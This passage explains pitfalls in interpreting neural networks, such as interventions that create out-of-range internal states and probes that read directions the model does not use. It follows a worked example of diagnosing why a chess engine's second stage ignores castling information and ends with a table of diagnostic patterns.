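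The opposite error occurs when an intervention creates an effect that is absent from normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The later layers may never have processed such a state, and it can activate pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. The change is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods often produce states outside the normal range, but they stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods' conclusions.

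A probe may also read a different direction from the one the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones inside a language model. The internal features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those that affected the model's behaviour, so examining the probe's weights could not replace intervening on the model.

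Brisk's developers swap the castling information between the two positions in each pair. They keep its values within the normal range and use a separate probe to check that the swap has worked. The preferred move changes in 2 of the 200 positions, about as often as after a random change of the same size. This result could still be a false negative if the castling information also travels by another route.

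The developers therefore retrain the second stage again on the same training positions, this time without supplying the castling right. It now gets 69 of the new pairs right, compared with 72 when they supplied it. The second stage could only have got this information from the first stage's numbers, so the shortcut had left the information unused rather than erased it. The repair does not require a new encoder. Before adopting it, the developers would need to repeat the comparison on ordinary positions, because the second stage could have learned to castle more often and become worse elsewhere.

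The table gives the typical pattern for each diagnosis. A system with several faults may match more than one row.

| Diagnosis | Reference and rare cases | Paired cases | Restored information or more computation | Internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless saving | Disagreements lose less than the saving is worth, including in rare groups | Both answers usually right | Little or no gain | Not needed |
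| Erased information | Costly errors where the information matters | Same answer to both | Supplying the information helps, but more computation or retraining later stages without it does not | Powerful probes fail on the pairs, and identical representations prove erasure |
| Unused information | Costly errors where the information matters | Same answer to both | Retraining later stages helps without new information | A probe separates the pairs, but changing the information has little effect on the output |
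| Too little computation | Errors mainly in cases that need long calculation | Some answers differ, but many are wrong | More computation helps without new information | The inputs are decodable, but the result of the missing calculation often is not |
| Inconclusive | References disagree, or the sample has too few rare cases | The pairs differ in more than one respect | Nothing helps, or the change adds information and computation together | The probe does as well on a control task, or random changes have as much effect as targeted ones |
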